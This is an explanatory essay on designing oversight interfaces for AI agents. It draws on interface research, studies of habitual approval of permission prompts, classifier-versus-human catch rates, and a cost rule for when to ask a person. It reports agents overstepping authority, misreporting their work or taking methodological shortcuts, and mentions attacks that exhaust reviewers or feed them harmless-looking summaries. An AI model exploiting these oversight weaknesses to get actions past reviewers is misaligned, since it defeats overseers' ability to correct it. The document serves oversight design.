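# Designing oversight interfaces for AI agents: lessons from humane interface design

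## What an oversight interface has to do, and the interface research behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). A person states a goal, and the agent works out the steps and takes them, often dozens in a row without further input. The oversight interface is the set of screens and controls a person uses to follow, approve, correct and stop the agent. This person, the overseer, is often the one who gave the agent its task.

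Much of the research relevant to oversight interfaces predates AI agents. From the early 1980s on, researchers in human-computer interaction worked out why some programs are easier to control than others, mostly studying programs in which the user performed every step. Much of this work also applies to agents, but some of its lessons reverse when the user no longer performs the steps. The practical test of each lesson is whether people using an interface built on it catch the agent's errors or rubber-stamp them, which means approving them without examining them.

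The following discussion uses an invented example. An engineer, who is also the overseer, tells an agent to delete the unused test databases in a firm's cloud account. The agent takes 60 actions: 50 look-ups, 7 reversible changes and 3 deletions. The finance team still reads one of the three databases it picks for deletion, test-billing, once a quarter. That deletion is the only one of the 60 actions that needs correction.

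### Four jobs

To save test-billing, the engineer has to do four things before the deletion runs. She has to notice that a deletion is coming in a run that consists mostly of look-ups, understand which database it concerns and what deleting it would do, judge whether that is what she wanted, and intervene by refusing, correcting or stopping the action.

Any one of these can fail even if the others go well. An engineer answering email in another window doesn't notice the prompt. If the prompt identifies the database only by a string of digits, she notices the prompt but doesn't understand it. If she reads the name test-billing but has never heard of the quarterly finance report, she understands the action but misjudges it. If she finds the stop button two seconds too late, she judges the action correctly but fails to stop it. A louder alert would help only in the first case.

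According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a "human in the loop" may be setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions, stepping in during the run, inspecting the result or investigating an incident, and each role comes with different information and a different workload. The presence of an approval button doesn't show how well a person can oversee an agent. The same work recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort it takes and whether they recover a good state.

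### One thing at a time

In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, called an interface humane if it is "responsive to human needs and considerate of human frailties". The frailty that mattered most to him was attention. His premise in *Looking for a Humane Interface* (1997) was that people can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, with exceptions too few to matter in most design work. When they do several things at once, all but one run on habit.

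Jef Raskin called the one thing a person is conscious of at a given moment the locus of attention. O'Reilly's *Locus of Attention*, an extract from his book *The Humane Interface*, explains that he chose "locus" because it means a place, while "focus" can also be read as a verb. People control the locus only in part, and cannot, for example, obey an instruction not to think about an elephant.

A demanding task leaves little attention for anything else, so software causes trouble when it requires its user to keep track of both the work and the system's state. The design argument doesn't need the stronger claim that people can attend to only one thing, which a psychologist might want to qualify. Raskin's main example was the mode, a state of a system that changes what the same user action does. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong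 in the mode that is actually active. For example, an engineer makes a mode error by typing "go ahead" in the belief that the agent is only drafting a plan, when it is in fact free to act.

Raskin's remedy was to let the operation of the interface become a habit, so that the user's whole attention stays on the task. This is good advice for a text editor, but it only partly applies to an oversight interface. The engineer should be able to find the stop button by habit, as a driver finds the brake. She should not approve deletions by habit, because a habitual yes defeats the purpose of asking, as Raskin observed of prompts that confirm the deletion of a file. She also delegated the clean-up in order to do something else, so the databases are outside her locus of attention for most of the run. A design that works only if she gives 60 actions her undivided attention is not considerate of human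 frailties in Raskin's sense, even if the information on the screen is complete.

### The two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains why some programs feel like handling the thing itself and others like filling in forms about it. It describes two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution runs from the person's goals to the system, and she crosses it by translating what she wants into commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation runs back from the system to her goals, and she crosses it by reading the display and working out whether she got what she wanted. The more mental effort it takes to cross these gulfs, the less direct the interface feels.

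Their example for the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the only meter shows the current level. He has to watch it, remember earlier readings and compute the rate in his head. The display provides all the information he needs, but not as a rate. A second meter that shows the rate directly removes this work.

The engineer has the same problem with test-billing. A screen showing that the last read was 58 days ago is like the level meter. It is accurate, but likely to mislead anyone who does not ask what kind of use leaves gaps of that length. The same access log could also supply the equivalent of the rate meter, a line showing "Read once every three months, each time from a finance account."

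Hutchins and colleagues warned that practice can make a bad interface feel direct. They cite an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks of deleting a word and finds that his fingers have typed the command. The gulf between his intention and the command is as wide as before, but he has learned to cross it without noticing. So when experienced overseers say they feel at ease with an agent's log, that is weak evidence that the log shows them what they need.

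### Direct manipulation

The interface style that Hutchins and colleagues were explaining owes its name to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), collected programs whose users were enthusiastic about them, among them full-page text editors, the spreadsheet Visicalc and video games, and asked what they had in common. He restated the answer as three principles in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997):

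1. The objects and actions of interest stay visible all the time.
2. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons, and needs no complex command syntax.
3. Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effect on the object shows at once.

Shneiderman's favourite illustration was driving. The driver sees the road, turns the wheel, and corrects the turn as the view changes. For contrast, Shneiderman asked readers to imagine steering by typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then typing a second command to find out where the car was. He claimed that interfaces built on his principles let people see immediately whether an action furthers their goal and change course if it does not, and that people worry less because they can undo their actions.

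An agent that takes instructions through a chat window offers hardly any of this. The user can't see the databases, gives instructions by typing sentences, and may be unable to undo a deletion. But the first and third principles still apply to what the overseer sees, even when the agent performs the operations. An interface can show the databases themselves changing as the agent works, instead of only messages about them. It can also have the agent work in small steps that a person can reverse.

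The evidence for the style is mixed. Shneiderman cited a finding by Roberts that work with full-page editors took half as long as with editors that showed one line at a time. But he also described a series of studies in which people who had a detailed flowchart of a program understood and corrected it no better than people who had only the code. He concluded that whether a picture helps depends on its content. A user may also grasp a visual analogy quickly and then draw false conclusions from it about what the system permits. A diagram of an agent's run therefore doesn't necessarily help the person overseeing it.

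Hutchins and colleagues saw a different kind of limit, that some things are better described than done by hand. A repetitive operation belongs in a script, and pointing at objects is a poor way to refer to a whole class of them. "All the test databases that nobody uses" is such a class, which is a good part of the reason people would hand the job to an agent.

### Shneiderman against Maes

In the 1990s, Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory built software agents, programs that learned a user's interests and acted on the user's behalf. Maes and Shneiderman debated the two approaches publicly in January 1997, at a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and again that March at CHI 97, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Excerpts appeared as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

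Maes argued that people have to delegate once they have too much to keep track of, as they do with students or assistants. Twenty years earlier, a computer held a limited number of files, each where its one user had put it. A computer on the web gave access to a mass of material that changed without the user's involvement and that nobody could lay out on a screen. Its users also had less training than before. She argued that better displays do not remove the need to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she remarked, she would still want a mechanic to do it. She did not mind losing control over the details, so long as the job came out more or less right and saved her time.

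One of her group's agents, Kasbah, shows what she had in mind. A user could tell it to sell a second-hand CD, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and take up to two months. The agent then haggled with other agents by itself, within the limits the user had set.

Shneiderman argued that people accept responsibility for what they do with a computer when they understand the display and can predict what the system will do. He doubted that a program could work out a user's intentions from vague statements, and he thought agents would miss things that people see. When his team plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and days until a decision, they saw odd lines that they took for a bug. The points turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county. Nobody would have told an agent to look for this pattern, because nobody had thought of it.

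Shneiderman also raised the subject of oversight, complaining in his paper of that year that agent designs rarely let anyone monitor the agent's performance and that their advocates usually avoided the question of who is responsible for failures. He gave an example from the March debate, where he had lent his autofocus camera to a colleague. The colleague pointed it at the stage, but the camera focused on the poster behind, and almost every photograph was useless. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving poor instructions, but also the colleague who held the camera and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

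Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and said that users must be able to understand, control and bypass them. Shneiderman granted that adaptive algorithms might do useful work out of sight if the visible interface stayed predictable, and he favoured automation that makes users more productive while they keep their responsibility. That is close to augmentation, an aim associated with Douglas Engelbart, which means using a machine to make a person more capable instead of replacing them. By that measure, an agent that leaves the engineer knowing less about her firm's databases each month has a drawback, even if every deletion is correct.

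Maes's answer to a question about cockpits and medical systems has aged the most. She said she had kept to tasks in which an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Today's agents are no longer limited to such tasks. A wrong web page wastes a click, but the loss of test-billing may leave the finance team without its quarterly figures. Maes's argument for delegating holds up well, since nobody's load has shrunk since 1997, but her reason for being relaxed about errors does not. Neither speaker presented an experiment that compared the two styles on the same task, though Shneiderman closed with a plea for studies of real users on realistic tasks. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) answers that plea in part. It reports on observations of people using commercial AI agents, which it treats as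 a revival of the interface agents of the 1990s, and describes usability barriers that still limit how well people can delegate and oversee.

### What changes when an agent does the steps

When the engineer deletes databases by hand, she evaluates as she goes. She opens the list, reads the names, wonders about test-billing, and perhaps asks a colleague. She sees the result of each step before taking the next, and learns what she needs to know to judge the work. Once she hands the job to an agent, the gulf of execution almost closes, because she can request the work in one sentence. But the gulf of evaluation widens, because she has to judge 60 actions she did not choose, without what she would have learned by choosing them.

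Hutchins and colleagues wrote nothing about agents of this kind, so the widening is an inference from their account. They did distinguish an interface that presents a world of objects from one that works as a conversation about a world the user cannot see. In the conversational kind, the user deals with descriptions, such as "Three unused databases removed". The word "unused" is the agent's conclusion, and the engineer cannot check it from the sentence alone.

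Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe the change as a transfer of discretion along with action, because the user hands over both the task and the judgment about how to perform it. The engineer never defined "unused", so the agent had to choose a definition. If that definition looks back only a month or two, a database that people read quarterly will count as unused. Short requests often leave such gaps. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) draws on earlier studies which found that agents' interpretations diverged further from users' intentions as tasks became more complex, and that language models drawing charts made consequential choices without the user noticing.

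In a survey reported in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), experienced users rated the most severe failures of AI agents as also the hardest to notice. The researchers first searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the complaints into 23 categories of failure, such as overstepping the authority granted or misreporting what the agent had done. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate concrete scenarios. People who had never encountered a given failure rated it as less noticeable than did people who had. The survey collected opinions and did not test how many errors participants would find. Even so, its results give designers no reason to assume that users will notice a failure because it is severe.

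Legibility is how easily an observer can tell from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to do. The more legible the agent's behaviour, the less the overseer has to reconstruct. Fifty look-ups in no visible order are hard to interpret, but grouping them by database and ending each group with "keep" or "delete" makes their purpose much easier to see.

### Why a person in the loop is not enough

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control." It said the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and that users could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh criticize this promise in a report published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society. They argue that putting a person into the process does not produce oversight unless the agent's builders also supply mechanisms the person can use.

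Passi and Singh start from the claim that failure is ordinary in such systems. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong, so someone must be able to intervene. A person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, and has real control over its course. Knowledge, observation, control and intervention are therefore their four components of oversight. These are the conditions a person needs to do the work of noticing, understanding, judging and intervening. In the systems they observed, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control, because a prompt with two buttons is much easier to build than a record of the agent's work that people can follow. The user is then responsible for the agent's work without the means to oversee it. Passi and Singh borrow Madeleine Elish's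 term for someone in that position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the frames for each fly and then averaging across flies. Its output fell within the permitted tolerance, so the team at first counted the run as a success. Inspecting the agent's procedure revealed that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", an error that checking the output alone would have missed.

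Passi and Singh do not conclude that people should see everything. They cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. In the laboratory, a much smaller display helped. The lead researcher checked an analysis of walking by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines do not, something earlier has gone wrong. But the plot still looks plausible when an error shifts every label by a single video frame.

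Passi and Singh argue that such checks will remain worth the trouble as agents improve, because better agents still fail sometimes and people become complacent when a system nearly always works. They accept the stronger objection that an agent loses much of its value if users must review every action or spell out every detail beforehand. Designers therefore have to choose a few points at which to slow things down, but Passi and Singh's report gives little guidance on how to choose them.

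The fieldwork's cases come from one laboratory, and its reviewers were experts who examined the runs afterwards, with time to think. It can't show how often overseers miss errors or how much a better display would help. But a handful of clear cases is enough to show the central claim, that a person's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. An approval prompt that names test-billing and offers "allow" and "deny" would put the engineer in the loop, but her ability to answer it well would depend on whether the interface also had the line showing who reads the database and how often.

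## Why people approve without reading

With an approval prompt, the overseer allows or refuses one action before it runs. Approval prompts derive from confirmation boxes, such as "Are you sure you want to delete this file?" Interface designers have long argued against such boxes.

### How a confirmation becomes a habit

In a 2002 e-mail to Tom Gilb, a software consultant, Raskin defined a gesture as an action that people finish without conscious thought once they have started it. Typing the letter "t" is a gesture for a beginner, while a practised typist can type the whole word "the" as a single gesture. Repetition joins separate steps in this way, and *The Humane Interface* argues that people can hardly prevent it by resolving to pay attention.

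Suppose someone deletes files often, and a box asks her to confirm each deletion. At first she reads the question before answering. The answer is nearly always yes, so she comes to expect the box, and clicking OK becomes part of the same movement as giving the delete command. Aza Raskin, Jef's son and also an interface designer, writes in A List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* that the hands learn closing and clicking as "a single continuous gesture". When she one day selects the wrong file, she clicks OK out of habit and notices her mistake only afterwards, so the box has slowed down her correct deletions without preventing the wrong one.

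People can look at a confirmation box and still misread it. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000), an article about Raskin's book, gives an example. Its writer was taking minutes at a board meeting on a Palm Pilot when another member asked for a copy. The writer meant to choose "Beam Memo" but chose "Delete Memo" by accident, read the box that followed as "Beam current memo?" and clicked OK, which deleted the minutes. The box was meant to prevent this slip, but the writer was thinking about beaming and read the question they expected.

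Aza Raskin also argues against two obvious fixes. A more prominent warning makes people want to dismiss it sooner. Requiring an action that cannot become a habit, such as typing a game character's name before deleting the character, makes people concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they want to delete it. Both Raskins preferred undo, which helps once the person has noticed the mistake.

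In Artima's *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, restated the argument and said there were a number of arguments against it, especially in Jef Raskin's extreme form. He didn't say what they were, and he went on to praise Gmail's "Undo discard" link, which is Raskin's own remedy. Other sources argue more fully for keeping some confirmations. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, from a course on interface design, accepts that experts absorb a frequent confirmation into their routine, but allows one for significant actions that are very hard to reverse. Hart (2001), in *Taking advantage of reflexive responses*, proposes making "No" the default answer, so that someone who hits Return by reflex keeps the file. He admits that this is a burden but thinks it is easy to justify where the data matter. Neither proposal contradicts Raskin's mechanism, because habits need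 repetition. A box that appears twice a year appears too rarely to form much of a habit, unless it looks just like the boxes that appear every day.

Habitual approval is a worse problem with approval prompts than with confirmation boxes because the person approving didn't choose the action. Someone who deletes a file has at least picked it, so they may be startled if the result isn't what they intended. The engineer never picked test-billing, so if she approves its deletion by habit, nothing she sees afterwards will conflict with what she meant to do. She may learn of the loss only when the finance team next looks for its figures.

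### Warnings that people heeded

People respond differently to different warnings, so they don't dismiss every one by reflex. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. Each warning filled the page and discouraged the user from continuing. Firefox users continued past 7.2% of malware warnings and 9.1% of phishing warnings, while Chrome users continued past 23.2% and 18.0%. The gap between the browsers was much wider for SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. Firefox users continued past 33.0% of these and Chrome users past 70.2%.

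Design may explain only part of the 37-point gap. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and used the word "untrusted", and Akhawe and Felt thought these features probably helped, but they also found other explanations. Chrome gave users no way past the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so the warnings they could bypass were for less important sites. That could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, while Chrome repeated the warning on each visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would therefore click through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Firefox required three clicks to proceed and Chrome one, but this probably mattered little, because 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third.

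For approval prompts, comparing kinds of warning is more useful than comparing browsers. Most people obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always right. People obeyed SSL warnings less, and many of those came from harmless causes such as a badly configured server. People seem to learn how often a kind of warning signals a real threat. Click-through on Chrome's SSL warning also ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an unknown issuer, which suggests that some users were reading the explanation.

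The SSL warnings were also rare. Chrome recorded 16.7 million of them on 4.5 million installations in about five weeks, an average of fewer than four per installation. An agent that asked the engineer about all 60 of its actions would exceed that in the first few minutes, and 59 of the prompts would be about actions that needed no correction.

### What Claude Code's users approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives detailed figures on approval prompts for agents. It explains why the company's coding agent would by default stop asking permission for each action and instead rely on a classifier, a model that checks each proposed action and blocks any it flags as dangerous.

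Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused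 it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and that people refused 6 commands that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the overlap can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
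|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand cells under "Classifier allowed" show how much a person adds as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, or 5%. This raises the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. The shortfall suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people to recognize.

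This calculation gives the value of a reviewer who answers every prompt in a long stream. Nobody in the study reviewed only the few cases that a classifier found doubtful, so the calculation doesn't cover that kind of reviewer.

### How much the figures prove

The 97% approval rate is the weakest of these numbers as evidence that people approve without reading. If one of 2,000 prompts is dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses only that one and approves 99.95%. Two people who each refuse 60 of the 2,000 would both have the 97% rate that Anthropic reported, even if they reviewed very differently. One might refuse the dangerous command and 59 others that she would rather have done differently. The other might refuse whenever the interruption annoys him, whatever the prompt contains, and so have a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous command. Anthropic granted that most prompts probably concerned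 safe, routine commands, but still took the rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

Approval rates can mislead in other ways. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, not because they trust the agent more. A tool that infers a user's preferences from repeated approvals may therefore get them wrong. People who approve everything may also still intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users approved automatically more often but also interrupted their agents more often.

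The 39% figure has a similar limit, since people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, often because they want something else. But it does show that the same population of users readily says no when asked about something they have an opinion on.

The experiment avoids the problem because the experimenters knew which prompt was dangerous. Its main weakness is that the testers had nothing to lose. They were working in someone else's throwaway environment, and approving every prompt was a reasonable way to finish the job. Earlier laboratory work on browser warnings, which Akhawe and Felt review, shows how much this can matter. In one experiment, 53% of all participants clicked past a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to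 complete the task. Engineers guarding their own databases would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. We don't know how much more, though, and the testers did have the advantage of knowing they were being evaluated.

Low stakes explain the fall from 17% to 5% less easily, since the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so if the vendor did not randomly assign the dangerous command's position, some of the fall could reflect which testers got that far. In its article, Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the command. It also does not give a false alarm rate for the experiment, and an 89% catch rate is less useful if the classifier blocks a lot of harmless work.

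Anthropic evaluated its own product in an article announcing the product's wider use. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the article the next day (2026), readily believed that constant approval requests produce unsafe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, chiefly of the company's claims about resisting instructions that attackers plant in what an agent reads.

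Anthropic's evidence from real work agrees with the experiment but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

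*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports field data that don't come from a company selling an agent. It covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments they left on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Over the same period, the approval rate for human authors' pull requests in the same projects fell.

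Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: the reviewers had learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, they were overloaded, or they had become habituated. They favour habituation under a growing workload, reasoning that people who had only adjusted their trust would keep inspecting as closely as before. But the number of comments is a doubtful measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line also finds less to comment on when the code is better. Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code improved, and they say that if it did, the rising approval would be rational. Their data are consistent with the decline that Anthropic reported but don't settle why it happens.

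### Three reasons for a wrong yes

Even careful people approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who were not. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and answer more prompts, so the survey doesn't show that awareness does harm, but it gives little support to the idea that training on the risks would fix the problem.

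The engineer could wrongly approve the deletion of test-billing in at least three ways. In the first, she has answered 50 prompts about harmless look-ups and presses Enter on the next one before noticing that it is for a deletion. This is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. She would have stopped at the same prompt if it had come first. She needs fewer prompts, so that each one stands out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, before fatigue sets in.

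Suppose instead that she reads the prompt carefully. She sees that the agent calls test-billing unused, vaguely remembers someone in finance mentioning it, and approves anyway because she assumes the agent has checked. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Showing her evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's conclusion, such as the access log with the finance team's name in it, might help. Reducing the number of prompts won't, because she was already paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats fatigue and automation bias as separate targets for an attacker. It cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates some attacks that wear reviewers out with requests and others that give them a harmless-looking summary to trust.

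Even an attentive user may read the whole prompt and be unable to tell what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. The study examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted under both. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Users who can't interpret the command need a description of its effect, or someone with the expertise has to answer the prompt instead.

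Pressure to deliver makes all three worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the work is approved, and that firms should drop targets that reward volume. The engineer does benefit, because they gave the agent its task and want it finished. The same is true of most people who oversee their own agents.

In Anthropic's experiment, habituation during the session can explain why the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't so easily explain why about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work. Others may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment. The published counts don't distinguish between these explanations. If the figures carry over to other settings, a designer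 who only reduces the number of prompts should expect the catch rate to return to about 17%, which is still poor.

A much smaller experiment produced a far higher rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or deny each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those while refusing only about 6% of the actions the task required. The plain wording may have helped, but so may the short session and the constant practice in refusing, since more than a third of the prompts called for a refusal. Which unrequested actions participants allowed also indicates that they were reading the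 prompts, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

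## Deciding which actions need a person

Better wording helps only if people still read the prompts. Before wording any prompt, a designer has to decide which of the agent's actions should produce one and what should happen to the others. That decision depends on how valuable a person's answer is.

### What a question is worth

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to calculate whether an action needs a person. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, knew the debate between Shneiderman and Maes and wanted to combine direct manipulation with automation. His test program, LookOut, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and draft an appointment.

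Horvitz gave each outcome a value, called its utility and written u. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected values of acting and of doing nothing are:

- acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- doing nothing: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

On a graph against p, each of these is a straight line, and acting is better above the point where the lines cross. Asking adds another line. A needless question usually bothers the user less than a needless appointment, but when the user does want the appointment, asking is less useful than just making it. The program should therefore do nothing when p is low, act when p is high, and ask in between. The two thresholds shift with circumstances, since an interruption bothers the user more when they are concentrating on something else. LookOut's users could also set both thresholds by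 hand, without estimating any utilities.

The same reasoning gives a rule for approval prompts. Here the agent has already chosen an action, and p is the probability that the action is wrong. L is the loss if a wrong action runs, c is the cost of interrupting the overseer, and r is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions she stops. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p·L. With a prompt, the firm pays c and still loses (1 − r)·p·L through the wrong actions she approves. Asking is better when c + (1 − r)·p·L is less than p·L, which simplifies to

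r·p·L > c.

Horvitz had no separate term for r, because LookOut asked people about their own wishes, which they presumably knew.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong, that a wrong action costs $10,000, and that each prompt takes 30 seconds of an engineer's time, which costs $1 at $120 an hour. The expected loss is then $10 per action, so the overseer has to catch at least 10% of wrong actions for the prompt to pay for itself. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%, which would prevent $1.36 of expected loss per prompt, a net gain of $0.36. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught only 5%, which would prevent $0.50, a net loss of $0.50.

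The rule leaves out false alarms. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions their task required. If each needless refusal costs $5 in rework, false alarms add about $0.30 to the cost of a prompt and use up most of the $0.36.

It also treats r as fixed, although r falls as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the engineer's agent asks her to approve 50 look-ups and then a deletion that has a 5% chance of being wrong and would cost $10,000 if it were. If her catch rate has dropped from 17% to 5% by then, the deletion prompt prevents $25 of expected loss instead of $85. The look-up prompts have cost $50 of her time and another $60 in lost protection. The $60 is rough, since the testers' early and late rates came from different people, but a designer who judges each prompt separately will miss this cost.

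### Five treatments

Designers can rarely put numbers on p and L for every action, but they can ask whether an action is reversible, how much harm it would do if it were wrong, whether it reaches beyond the user's own workspace to other people or their data, and to what extent the user asked for it.

Reversibility, size of harm and reach mostly affect L. The wording of the request mostly affects p, because an agent that has to guess its target is more likely to pick a wrong one. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When the request named its target, at most 3% of runs included a proposal to act outside the permitted scope. With the broadest requests, which gave a range of ticket numbers without limiting the task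 to the user's own work, 31% to 75% of runs did, depending on the product.

A designer can go through the following treatments in order and stop at the first one that fits:

1. Forbid the action if it could do permanent harm that the firm could not absorb and the task does not require it.
2. Contain it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, if the agent can do the work there without affecting anything outside. A credential that only permits reading serves the same purpose for look-ups.
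3. Allow it with undo if it stays inside the user's workspace and she can reverse it cheaply after noticing a mistake.
4. Check it automatically if it reaches further but a program can tell from the request and the stated rules whether the user permits it.
5. Ask a person about what remains, provided that r·p·L exceeds c. If it doesn't, even an imperfect automatic check is the better choice.

Forbidding an action has to involve more than telling the agent not to take it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that neither detection nor undo can be enough when the harm is both irreversible and intolerable. That leaves withholding the permission from the agent, or sending the action through a separate process with its own authorization and no agent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also puts denial first,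 in a simpler scheme where rules block dangerous actions, then approve low-risk ones, and leave the rest to a person. It warns that coarse categories block safe work and that very fine ones are burdensome to maintain.

An action's reach depends on whom it affects as well as which files it touches. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting, and recommends that permissions name people as well as resources. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations, which sorts actions mainly by reach. By default, its agents read freely and change files in the user's own project without asking. They need confirmation to change files elsewhere and to submit any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

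It can be hard for an outside reviewer to judge whether a user authorized an action. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether each of 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks was authorized. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 judgments, and for 28 of the changes there was no clear majority for yes or no. When authorization is unclear, the prompt should go to whoever made the request or owns the affected data, because another reviewer may be guessing too.

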